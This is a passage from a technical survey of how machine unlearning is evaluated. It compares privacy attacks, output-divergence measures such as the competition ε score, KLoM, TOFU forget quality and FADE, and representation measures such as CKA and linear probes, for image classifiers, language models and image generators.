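The two scores detect different things. The divergence score compares each candidate with the original, and an unlearned network still behaves like the original in many ways, including making the same mistakes on images unrelated to the request. As with the matching centres in the clustering example, the score's success may therefore show only how the developer produced the model.

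A control experiment could measure the effect of descent. An evaluator would train a network on the retain set alone, use the unlearning method to delete images the network never saw, and run the same attack. If the attack still succeeded, descent would be enough to explain the result, and only success above that level would be evidence about the forget set.

The membership score is more revealing, because it measures how a candidate handles the particular images in the request. An unusually low score comes from the unlearning itself, which singled out these images and pushed the model away from the right answers. It isn't left over from training, which makes a model more confident on its examples and would raise the score. The difference may not matter much to the person in the photograph, because evidence that the photograph was removed also proves that it was once in the training set.

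PrivLeak is mostly unaffected by the unlearned model's descent from the original. It compares how easily a single model predicts forget passages and held-out passages, and in the News part both are random draws from the same collection. Descent could make the forget passages easier to predict than the held-out ones, but it can't explain why they became harder.

### Traces in language models

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise an unlearned language model from its answers or from the numbers it computes just before choosing a word. The classifier was more than 90% accurate even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to detect. The internal numbers gave clearer signals than the text.

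However, Chen and colleagues trained the classifier to separate unlearned models from *original* ones. A retrained model would also differ from the original, so the classifier might flag it too. The result is good evidence that unlearning changes a model's general behaviour in a consistent way, but it doesn't show whether the change goes beyond what retraining would cause.

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested the narrower question of whether an attacker can tell *what* the developer removed. They made 258 unlearned versions of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, under varying conditions. In the main test, called FUMA, the attacker receives five candidate questions and a model that has unlearned one of them and its answer, and must pick the unlearned question. Another language model, GPT-4, picked correctly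 22.5% of the time when given only the generated text, compared with 20% by chance. Ranking the questions by loss worked about as badly.

With access to the weights, the attacker's success rate rose to 99%. The developer had unlearned the question by training a small set of added weights, so the attacker could compare how strongly the added and older weights responded to each question. With a simpler measure that treated all the weights alike, the attacker found the question only 35% to 41% of the time. The 99% figure may therefore depend on the attacker being able to tell which weights the developer trained to unlearn the question.

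Unlearning that teaches a model to refuse can be far easier to notice. A retrained model would answer questions about a person it had never read about as it would for any stranger, perhaps by guessing or saying it doesn't know. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that conspicuous refusals can reveal what a developer removed, even to someone who sees only the model's text.

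### Damage around the forgotten examples

Several papers use "over-unlearning" to mean different things. Lee and colleagues use it for an abnormally high loss on the forget set, which is over-forgetting. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, use it for harm to *retained* data close to the forget set, which is collateral damage. They measure this harm by slightly altering the forget images and comparing the unlearned model's predictions on them with the original model's, after taking out the forgotten class and rescaling the rest. Because the comparison is with the original model, it doesn't measure whether the loss on forgotten examples is too high for a model that never saw them.

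Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare unlearning with retraining, and their results show how much over-forgetting and collateral damage can differ. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then deleted half of the couch pictures. The other half stayed in the retain set, so a retrained network still learns what a couch looks like. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

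| Model | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 99.6 |
| Teacher trained on similar images | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |
| Teacher trained on random images | 20.0 | 97.6 | 37.6 | 99.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on the retain set as a whole, but by 33.1 points on the retained couches, which are only about half a percent of the set and so barely affect the average. The model was also still 21 points too accurate on the couches it was supposed to forget, and running the method longer to correct this would probably have further reduced accuracy on the retained ones. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would change without the deleted examples, did even better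 on the overall average but lost 25 points on the retained couches.

Dolgova and Stich derive the pattern for a linear model, which predicts by taking the inner product of its weights with an example's features. Gradient ascent on a deleted example with features x_f changes the weights by some multiple a of x_f. The prediction for another example with features x_q therefore changes by a⟨x_q, x_f⟩. Compared with retraining, the extra squared error on that example is, apart from a small remainder,

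c · σ² · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²,

where σ² is the noise in the data and c doesn't depend on x_q. If all the feature vectors have length 1, the inner product is a measure of similarity between −1 and 1. A retained example with similarity 0.9 to the deleted one then suffers nine times the damage of an example with similarity 0.3. In a real network the features are those of an inner layer, and the experiments showed the same tendency. After the deletion of all the nines from a collection of handwritten digits, the digits that the network represented most like nines lost the most accuracy.

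Training on the retain set as well doesn't fully repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich analyse a method that trains on the forget examples with random labels and on the retain set with the true labels. In their simplified model, this can restore the retrained model's predictions on the retained examples, but not on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. They trace the remaining error to the random labels, which are the wrong target.

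The remedy is to train a small "teacher" network on the retained images most similar to the forget set. The main network then learns to match the teacher's predictions on the deleted images. This brought accuracy on the deleted couches within 6 points of retraining, and accuracy on the retained couches within about 2. When the teacher was trained on random retained images instead, it hardly ever recognised a couch. The main network then over-forgot the deleted couches by 27 points, and its accuracy on new couches fell by 12 points, although it still classified the retained ones nearly as well as before.

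The damage may not spread the same way through language models. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that unlearning a single example from a language model mostly left similar examples intact, and the model could still answer questions about them. In one case, however, the model lost its basic ability to answer those questions, which the paper also calls "over-unlearning".

Outsiders might also learn something from local damage. If a classifier does well on chairs and beds but poorly on couches, its users might guess that a deletion request concerned couches. They could not tell from this which pictures of couches the developer had deleted.

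### When detection harms someone

Detection does harm if it tells an outsider something new that the person concerned wanted to keep private, but often it doesn't. If a provider has announced that it removed the Harry Potter novels from its model, someone who detects the unlearning learns nothing new. The removal of a particular book hardly needs to be kept secret anyway. The book's author may welcome a visible trace as a sign that the provider acted on the request, although it proves only that the provider did something to the model. When the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, a developer may openly want the model to do worse than a retrained one.

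Medical records are different, as Lee and colleagues illustrate with a model for diagnosing a disease. An outsider who can tell from a suspiciously low or high loss that a patient's record was in the training set can connect the patient with the disease. Au and colleagues describe a clinical assistant whose developer has removed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. An odd refusal when somebody asks about the two together would disclose the link, even though the assistant never states it.

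The attacker usually needs some idea of what to look for, but a rough idea may be enough. Deepak and colleagues also tried their attack without a short list of candidates. With access to the weights, the attack first narrowed down the topic and then found the removed question among 2,878 possibilities in 90% of the 30 models tested. A user who can only read a model's answers would have a much harder time finding what was removed, at least if the unlearning method doesn't produce refusals.

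The before-and-after comparison that exposed deletions by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' exact method also works on deep networks. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on image networks with SISA, an exact method that retrains only the affected sub-models. The attack compared predictions before and after the deletion to sort images into deleted, retained and never used, with an overall F1 score of 95.6%, where 100% would mean no errors. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* reports that an attacker with access to both versions of a language model can even extract deleted data after full retraining. A provider can withdraw the old version if it hosts the model itself, but not if it has published the weights.

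People who never asked for deletion may also lose some privacy. Fu and colleagues ran an ordinary membership inference attack on image networks before and after retraining without the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the attack correctly flagged 80% of retained images as training data before retraining and 91% after. The share also rose on three other image datasets. These figures don't include how often the attack wrongly flagged images from outside the training set, so part of the increase may come from the attack flagging more images whether or not they were used in training.

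## Comparing the outputs of unlearned and retrained models

An evaluator who has retrained a model as a reference can give it and the unlearned model the same inputs and compare their outputs. The simplest comparison is the *accuracy gap*, the absolute difference between the two models' accuracy on the forget set. It requires one pair of models and a labelled forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call it arguably the most common measure of its kind. The gap was eight points for the finetuned age classifier in the NeurIPS competition.

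The unlearned and retrained models can differ greatly even when the accuracy gap between them is zero. If each misjudges 14 of 100 forgotten photographs, the gap is zero even if they misjudge entirely different ones and so disagree on 28. Accuracy also ignores confidence. A model that gives the correct age group a probability of 99% and one that gives it 55% are both right, although membership inference could easily distinguish them. An average can also hide the mixture of under-forgetting and over-forgetting that Yu and colleagues found.

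### The competition score

Triantafillou and colleagues designed the competition's score to find such differences photograph by photograph. It estimates the ε of (ε, δ)-unlearning from outputs, in six steps:

1. Train N original models on all the data and N retrained models on the retain set, each with its own random seed. Apply the unlearning method to every original model.
2. Show one forget photograph to all the unlearned and retrained models. Take the probability p that each gives to the correct age group and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50% and about 4.6 for 99%. The photograph now has N numbers from each group.
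3. Try many simple rules for telling the two groups apart. Some rules use one threshold and assign everything above it to the group with the higher median. Others use two thresholds and assign everything between them to the group with the sharper peak.
4. Count each rule's errors and convert them to an estimate of ε. Keep the largest estimate, which comes from the strongest attack.
5. Convert ε to points, 2/2ⁿ, where n is ε/0.5 rounded down.
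6. Average the points over the forget set. Multiply the average by the unlearned model's accuracy as a fraction of the retrained model's, once for the retain set and once for the test set.

The formula in step 4 is the pair of error inequalities for (ε, δ)-unlearning, solved for ε:

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }.

Suppose the best rule for one photograph mistakes 20% of the unlearned models for retrained ones and 20% of the retrained models for unlearned ones. With δ = 0, both terms are ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, so ε ≈ 1.39. Dividing by 0.5 gives 2.77, n is 2, and the photograph earns half a point out of a possible two. (The paper's text numbers the bins from 1, while its formula gives 0 for the smallest ε. Starting from 1 would halve every score and leave the ranking unchanged.)

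The two-threshold rules are meant for unlearning methods whose models all respond to a photograph in nearly the same way. If retrained models' outputs for the photograph range from 40% to 95% and unlearned models' outputs are always about 75%, no single threshold separates the groups well, but a pair of thresholds just below and just above 75% does. Triantafillou and colleagues found several such cases.

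Points fall so quickly as ε rises that the worst-handled photographs barely affect the score. An ε below 0.5 earns two points, and an ε of 3 earns 0.03. A method that handles half the photographs perfectly and fails completely on the rest averages one point, twice as much as a method that reaches an ε of 1.39 on every photograph. The average is a reasonable way to rank methods, but it poorly describes what each person who asked for deletion received. The organisers considered using the largest ε instead, but they worried that it would be too pessimistic, and many methods had similar worst cases. Some photographs were hard for all twelve methods they analysed.

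The score also doesn't distinguish under-forgetting from over-forgetting. Either group may have the higher numbers, so ε is the same whether the unlearned models are too sure of the correct answer or not sure enough. PrivLeak is more informative here because it has a sign.

The number of models limits how large a difference the score can measure. With 512 models in each group, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the largest finite estimate of ε is about 6.2. If both of a rule's error rates are zero, ε counts as infinite. If only one is zero, the organisers discard the rule, assuming that more models would have produced some errors. They also choose the best rule using the same models they use to count its errors, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. When they counted errors on fresh models, scores rose somewhat but the order of the methods stayed the same.

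Triantafillou and colleagues then compared the accuracy gap with their own measure of forgetting. Simple finetuning did badly on both, but several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. The researchers conclude that the gap is not a good proxy for (ε, δ)-unlearning. The entry with the best forgetting score, Sebastian, reset 99% of the network's weights in most layers and then trained on the retain set. Its score also fell the most when the organisers adjusted for accuracy on other data.

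This comparison requires training many models. During the competition, the organisers made 512 unlearned models from a single original and compared them with 512 retrained ones. Their later analysis used 1,024 models per group, and its most thorough version repeated everything 20 times with fresh models, for a total of 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Versions that used less computation mostly gave the same ranking, although one of the top methods was underrated when every run started from the same original model. Training this many models is feasible for an 18-layer network and about 30,000 photographs, but not for a large language model.

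The organisers concede that an evaluation that takes more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning, unless its result carries over to other requests and other data. Their evidence on whether results carry over is mixed. On a dataset of handwritten characters, with only light retuning, some of the leading entries beat older methods but others didn't, and the organisers found no settings that worked for one entry.

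### Attacks fitted to single examples

Attacks are much better at telling unlearned models from retrained ones when they use a separate rule for each photograph. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these *per-example attacks* from *population attacks*, which apply one rule to every example. Suppose retrained models typically have 99% confidence on an ordinary face and 30% on an unusual one, while an unlearned model has 90% on both. Across a large population, 90% is unremarkable. An attacker who knows the typical confidence for each face can see that 90% is too low for the ordinary face and much too high for the unusual one.

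For a given example, the U-LiRA attack trains many models on datasets that contain it and unlearns it from each, then trains many others without it. It fits one bell curve to the unlearned models' outputs on the example and another to the outputs of the models that never saw it. Given a new model, the attacker compares the heights of the two curves at that model's output. For instance, the curve for unlearned models might have a mean of 2 and the other a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two kinds of model are equally likely beforehand, an output of 2.5 then has a 73% probability of coming from an unlearned model.

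Hayes and colleagues tested image classifiers and PaLM 2, a Google language model. Many unlearned models that had seemed private under population attacks were easy to distinguish from retrained ones. Unlearning made some examples in the forget set harder to attack and others easier. With two of the leading methods, more than half of the retained examples also became easier to attack. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple way of stopping the unlearning at a different time for each example, but it didn't help.

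Substituting a population attack doesn't necessarily save much computation either. Triantafillou and colleagues compared the success of one such attack on unlearned and retrained models. Even with 500 runs of each, the confidence intervals were too wide to show whether the attack agreed with their main score.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that U-LiRA conflates two questions. The first, about privacy, is whether an outsider with the unlearned model can tell a deleted example from one that was never in the training data. The second is whether the unlearned model responds to a deleted example as a retrained model would. Their framework, RULI, uses a different comparison group for each. To measure privacy, it compares models that unlearned the example with models that never trained on it but unlearned *other*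 examples. Both groups have gone through unlearning, so the procedure's general side effects can't be used to tell them apart. To measure closeness to retraining, it compares models that unlearned the example with models that never trained on it and never unlearned anything.

RULI also concentrates on the examples most at risk. Naderloui and colleagues used an ordinary membership attack to find 600 CIFAR-10 images that networks memorise strongly. They mixed these with 600 that networks barely memorise, and had the methods forget images from both groups. The privacy results below are for the strongly memorised images. The detection rates are the share of deleted images an attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of the others.

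| Unlearning method | Privacy attack, accuracy | Privacy attack, detection rate | Closeness test, accuracy | Closeness test, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 Sparse | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |
| SCRUB | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |

ℓ1 Sparse removes a network's smallest weights and then finetunes it on the retain set. An outsider can barely tell which images it deleted, yet its responses differ clearly from those of a retrained network. It fails as a substitute for retraining, but it may be good enough for a person who only wants to hide that their picture was there. It also did considerable collateral damage. In a related experiment, it classified 95% of the whole retain set correctly but only 45% of the strongly memorised images in it, against 96% for a retrained network. SCRUB, which pushes the network's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, did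 less of this damage but protected the deleted images less well.

These experiments also confirm that two methods can have similar accuracy gaps but differ widely in how many deleted images a privacy attack detects. In one comparison, SCRUB and a version of gradient ascent had gaps of 7.5 and 7.75 points, but the attack detected 8.5% of the strongly memorised deleted images after SCRUB and 22.75% after gradient ascent.

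Much of RULI's strength comes from its choice of images. When Naderloui and colleagues ran their own implementation of U-LiRA against SCRUB, switching from random images of one class to strongly memorised ones raised the detection rate from 1.1% to 8.6%. RULI's statistical test raised it to 11.8%. An evaluator who deletes random images will therefore probably underestimate the leak, whichever attack they use. RULI also needs less compute. For 1,200 images, it used about 36 times as much as training a single model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA.

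### An advantage of exactly zero for retraining

The forget set and the test data can differ in ways unrelated to training, which biases a membership attack's score. One way to correct for this is to subtract the attack's score on retrained models. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, instead design a cryptographic game in which the bias cancels by construction.

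An evaluator randomly splits a dataset into a retain set R, a forget set F and a test set T, with F and T the same size. The developer trains on R and F together and then unlearns F. The attacker receives the unlearned model and a supply of examples that come either all from F or all from T, and has to guess which. The *advantage* is the difference between two averages over all possible splits:

advantage = | average P(attacker guesses T, given examples from F) − average P(attacker guesses T, given examples from T) |.

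An attacker who guesses "T" equally often in both cases has learned nothing, so their advantage is zero. Tu and colleagues define the quality of an unlearning method as 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient attacker can achieve.

The proof that retraining scores exactly zero uses a symmetry between the forget and test sets. Every split (R, F, T) has a mirror image (R, T, F), in which these two sets are swapped. Because a retrained model depends only on R, retraining gives the same distribution of models for both splits. The attacker therefore sees the same examples alongside the same models, whether the examples come from F in one split or T in the other. Every probability in the first average also appears in the second, so the difference is zero whatever the attacker does. For example, an attacker who guesses that every blurred photograph was forgotten gains when the blurred photographs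 are in F and loses just as much in the mirror split. An attack on a single split has no mirror split to cancel its gains or losses, so a retrained model can score above zero, as it did when Khan and colleagues measured 0.19.

Training models for every split is impossible in practice, so Tu and colleagues also offer an approximation called the SWAP test. The symmetry argument holds even for a single split and its mirror image.

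The game requires an evaluator who can choose which data to forget. It can measure how well an algorithm handles random requests, but not how well it handles one actual request, such as a request to forget all the photographs of a certain person, because no mirror-image request exists. Like PrivLeak, the advantage has to be read together with accuracy on other data, because a method that always returned the same useless network would have an advantage of zero.

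### Comparing histograms directly

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple case that U-LiRA has the same weakness. Suppose an unlearning method always returns a model that gives the same output for every image. The attacker recognizes that output as typical of unlearned models and guesses "unlearned" every time. This guess is always right for deleted images and always wrong for images the model never saw, so the attacker's accuracy averages 50%, which looks like perfect unlearning. This also happens with real methods. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect U-LiRA score by giving up about 20% in accuracy on new images.

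Georgiev and colleagues leave out the attacker. They train 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models and record each model's *margin* on an image, a number that expresses how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others. They sort the margins into 20 bins and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms:

KLoM = Σ r_b · ln(r_b / u_b),

where r_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and u_b the share of unlearned models. The name is short for "KL divergence of margins". Matching histograms give 0. The constant model fails, because all its margins fall into one bin while those of retrained models spread over several.

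The formula divides by zero when a bin contains retrained models but no unlearned ones, so Georgiev and colleagues replace an empty share with 0.00001. This caps KLoM at ln(100,000), or about 11.5, which it reaches when all the retrained models are in one bin and no unlearned models are in it. Once the histograms no longer overlap, the score therefore depends very little on how far apart they are. Like the competition's ε, it doesn't show the direction of the difference.

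An evaluator can compute KLoM for any image, including retained and new ones, and so can also detect collateral damage. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th-percentile score in each group, which shows how a method performs on the images it handles worst. Their forget sets were small, and some consisted of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. By KLoM, older methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

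Georgiev and colleagues trace the failures to what they call *missing targets*. Unlearning should raise the loss on a forgotten image only to its level under retraining, but the developer doesn't know that level, and it differs from image to image. SCRUB reached it at different times for different images and then overshot. When they supplied the targets by finetuning the original model on a retrained model's outputs, the result came close to retraining on all three groups of images, with less than 5% of the computation. So finetuning could bring these networks from the original weights to the right behaviour once the targets were known.

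KLoM's histograms need enough models to fill their bins. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) computes KLoM with ten models and ten bins. Under Georgiev and colleagues' rule for empty bins, a single retrained model in a bin with no unlearned models adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.00001) ≈ 0.92 to the score. With 100 models, it adds 0.07. Two groups of ten properly retrained models could therefore easily appear to differ. The paper also reports that a modified training procedure often halves the score on retained images. That comparison is more reliable than a score for a single image would be, because it uses many images.

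### TOFU's forget quality

A classifier gives one probability for the correct class, but a language model can phrase the right answer in many ways. *TOFU*, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, therefore uses a fixed list of answers. Its questions and answers are about made-up authors, so no model can know them from elsewhere. The evaluator trains a language model on all the questions and answers to get the original model, and on the retain set alone to get the retrained one. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

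For each forgotten question, the evaluator takes a paraphrase of the correct answer and several altered versions that are false. The *truth ratio* is

truth ratio = (average of P(false answer)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/length),

where length is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. Taking the root stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.001, for example, gets 0.001^(1/10) ≈ 0.5. If a model that has memorised the answer gives the true version 0.8 and the false ones 0.2 on average, its truth ratio is 0.25. A model that has never read about the author should find true and false versions about equally plausible, which gives a ratio near 1.

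The evaluator computes the ratios for all the forgotten questions, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then gives a p-value. *Forget quality* is the base-10 logarithm of this p-value, so 0 is the best possible score and −5 means a p-value of 0.00001. (Whether a high p-value can show that two models are close is a separate problem.)

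The result depends heavily on which answers are chosen for the comparison. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited forgotten answers word for word, for instance that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrased answers used for scoring with the original wording, forget quality was −31.05. A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure by TOFU's own standard, but the rise of more than 15 points could be misread as progress.

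The truth ratio also doesn't show how large the underlying probabilities are. A model that assigns a probability of 0.3 to both true and false answers has a truth ratio of 1, and so does a model that assigns 0.0001 to both because it no longer produces sensible sentences. This probably explains why the inverted hinge loss method had nearly ideal forget quality on the 10% forget set, even though the model repeated the word "the" when asked for the profession of a forgotten author's father.

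### FADE

Cho and colleagues propose comparing everything the two models might answer. Their measure, FADE, adds up two averages:

FADE = average of ln(p_retrained(x)/p_unlearned(x)) over answers x from the retrained model + average of ln(p_unlearned(x)/p_retrained(x)) over answers x from the unlearned model.

Both terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, taken in opposite directions. The evaluator has each model answer every forgotten question 100 times and computes how probable each answer is under both models. The first term is large if the unlearned model rarely gives the answers that a retrained model gives. The second is large if the unlearned model gives answers that a retrained one wouldn't.

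When asked about the father's profession, one retrained model's most likely answer was "a professional videographer", with a probability of about 30%. A second retrained model gave this answer a probability of 6%. A model unlearned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer refusals, gave it less than one in a million. The first term averages the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability and the other model's. For this answer, the logarithm is about 1.6 for the second retrained model, 13.2 for DPO and over 1,800 for gradient ascent. The three retrained models hadn't learned the correct answer, but they gave similar answers, and "dermatologist" was common in all three. The unlearned models repeated a word, wrote gibberish or often declined to answer.

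Cho and colleagues also computed FADE between models retrained with different random seeds, as a baseline. None of the five unlearning methods came near this baseline on TOFU. Two levelled off well above it, while gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on the retain set moved further from it the longer they ran.

The numbers are clearer for image generators. Cho and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an open model, on pictures in 50 artistic styles and then removed one style at a time. The usual score for style removal is the share of generated pictures that a classifier does not assign to the removed style. The table shows the results for Van Gogh.

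| Model | Pictures not classified as Van Gogh | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Retrained, other seed | 99% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

EDiff and ESD have nearly perfect removal scores, as does the retrained model, so a near-perfect score is the right target. But all four methods end up further from the retrained model than the original model was. Results for Monet and Picasso were similar. The pictures show that the methods differ from retraining in style. When prompted for a Van Gogh, retrained models produce pictures in some other recognisable style, which is much the same for every seed, while EDiff and ESD produce pictures with hardly any style. Cho and colleagues regard this as a case of the Streisand effect, because an observer could tell from the EDiff and ESD pictures which painter the developer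 removed.

A model can have a high FADE without remembering much. The original model is far from the retrained model because it still produces Van Gogh-style images, and EDiff is far from it for nearly the opposite reason. FADE doesn't distinguish these cases because it is symmetric and has no sign. It also has no upper limit, so a few extremely improbable answers can dominate the total. For text, differences in phrasing count as well as differences in content.

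The figures for images need some caution. Computing the exact probability of a picture under such a generator takes too much computation to be practical, so Cho and colleagues estimate the ratios from how well each model removes artificial noise from a picture. They assume that the approximation error is similar in both models, which is plausible for two retrained models but less so when one has been through an unusual unlearning procedure. Their retrained models were also trained without any of the three painters' work, while each unlearned model had only one painter removed. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference between 2 and 328, but the order of the four methods is less certain. Other researchers have begun to adopt the measure. *TILDE* (2026), which presents a method for removing concepts from image generators, reports FADE alongside the usual accuracy scores.

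### Recovering what the model knew before

Forgetting can also mean recovering correct knowledge. In *RESTOR* (2024), Rezaei and colleagues start with a language model that answers factual questions correctly and train it further on documents with false statements about the same subjects, until it gets the answers wrong. They then apply an unlearning method to the false documents and ask the questions again. The original model serves as the reference, so no retraining is needed.

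Some methods removed the false answers without restoring the true ones. A model never trained on the false documents would still give the true answers, so an unlearned model that answers "I don't know" has lost too much information. These methods would still score well on removal, and might also pass a privacy test.

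## Comparing internal representations

An evaluator who has a model's weights can also examine the steps between input and output. Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its *activations*. In an image classifier, the activations just before the final layer are the image's *features*. The final layer, the *head*, is linear and converts the features into one score per class. For example, ResNet-18 computes 512 features for a CIFAR-10 image and converts them into ten scores.

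A classifier's head reduces its features to a smaller number of scores. This loses information, so two models can agree in every output and still differ inside. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves this. The head is a matrix W with far more columns than rows, so some non-zero vector z satisfies Wz = 0. If a retrained model has features h(x), a second model with the same head can have features h(x) + z for forgotten images and h(x) for all others. The second model's scores for a forgotten image are W(h(x) + z) = Wh(x), the same as the retrained model's, but its features for that image differ by z.

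Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove more generally that for any model, one can construct another that gives identical outputs on every input but has a hidden layer that also contains all the original model's features, connected to the output by weights of zero. The two models must get the same score on accuracy, query-based membership attacks and distances between outputs. The researchers conclude that output scores cannot prove forgetting. A cruder trick is to delete the head's output for the forgotten class, which reduces forget accuracy to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Unlike the first construction, this trick might be detected by comparing all the class probabilities with those of retrained models.

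The proof shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary unlearning methods produce them. Someone who can only send queries gains nothing from the hidden copy, because the model answers every query as the other model would. The copy matters to people who can read the activations, reuse the features for another task or train the model further, as with the backdoor that came back after a few training steps. Anyone can do these things once a developer has published the weights.

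### Comparing networks with different coordinates

Two networks trained from different seeds don't arrange their features in the same way. Feature 17 may respond to stripes in one network and to nothing recognisable in the other, so subtracting one list from the other is meaningless. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing which images each network treats as similar. Let X hold one network's features for n images, one row per image, after subtracting the average row, and let Y hold the other network's. XXᵀ is then an n × n table with the inner product of every pair of images, and

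CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Each factor in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and near 0 if they have little in common. Rotating a network's features leaves all the inner products unchanged, so it doesn't affect CKA.

Other measures test how well the features support classification. A *linear probe* keeps the network fixed and trains a new head on labelled images, including images of the forgotten class. A nearest-centre classifier assigns an image to the class with the closest average features, and a nearest-neighbour classifier assigns it to the most common class among the images with the most similar features. An evaluator can compare the resulting accuracies between networks even if their features use different coordinates.

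### Closer to the original than to the retrained model

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used nine unlearning methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes from a network trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. All nine left the network more similar to the original than to the retrained model, as measured by CKA on three other image collections. Several methods scored nearly as well on accuracy when they changed only the head, and Kim and colleagues infer that such methods mainly adjust the head and leave the features alone.

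In a second experiment, they chose the 100 classes most similar to a collection of pictures of 200 bird species. They then tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could recognise the birds from each network's features.

| Model | Forget accuracy, random classes | CKA with retrained model, household objects (×100) | Bird recognition after removing bird-like classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 89.8 | 43.4% |
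| Retrained | 0.0% | 100 | 23.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 91.6 | 37.3% |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 90.7 | 33.6% |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1% | 85.6 | 13.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 8.3 | 3.0% |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network to assign each forgotten image to the most likely remaining class. DUCK moves the forgotten image's features towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. Contrastive unlearning separates forgotten from retained images in feature space.

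The CKA result is weak evidence that the unlearned model retains anything from the forgotten data. As in the detection attacks, the model may resemble the original only because it was derived from it. If the forget set had never influenced the original model, correct unlearning would change nothing. The unlearned model would then have a CKA of 100 with the original and a lower CKA with any network retrained from a different seed, so it would fail the test that Kim and colleagues apply.

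They also treat a CKA of 100 as the ideal, which is the score a model gets when compared with itself. The CKA between two separately retrained models is a more useful target. If that were about 91, pseudo-labelling would already have reached it.

The bird experiment is more convincing. Two networks trained on the same data from different seeds usually reach similar accuracy, so shared ancestry can't easily explain why the pseudo-labelling network classified 37.3% of the birds correctly and the retrained model only 23.9%. The unlearned network kept features that the original learned from the removed classes. The contrastive unlearning network scored ten points below the retrained model. Both methods brought forget accuracy under 1%, so their removal scores would have been about equal, even though pseudo-labelling forgot too little and contrastive unlearning forgot too much.

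### Probing for the forgotten class

Gao and colleagues describe much current unlearning as "shallow". After removing a class, they trained linear probes on the features, and the probes could often recognise the class nearly as well as before. The average features of the forgotten class no longer matched the head's weights for it, while the match for retained classes stayed almost perfect. Changing the head alone gave comparable forget and retain accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class when they removed one class from CIFAR-10. The last column shows probe results for CIFAR-100.

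| Model | Output | Linear probe | Nearest centre | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 79.0% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 77.8% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% | 67.2% |
| SVD | 0.0% | 61.8% | 34.5% | 67.0% |

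A probe can recognise a class the network never saw because features learned from other classes also help identify it. For example, a network trained on birds and trucks already has most of the features a probe needs to pick out aeroplanes after training on labelled examples. Zero accuracy on the forgotten class is therefore the wrong target for a probe, although it is the right one for the network's output.

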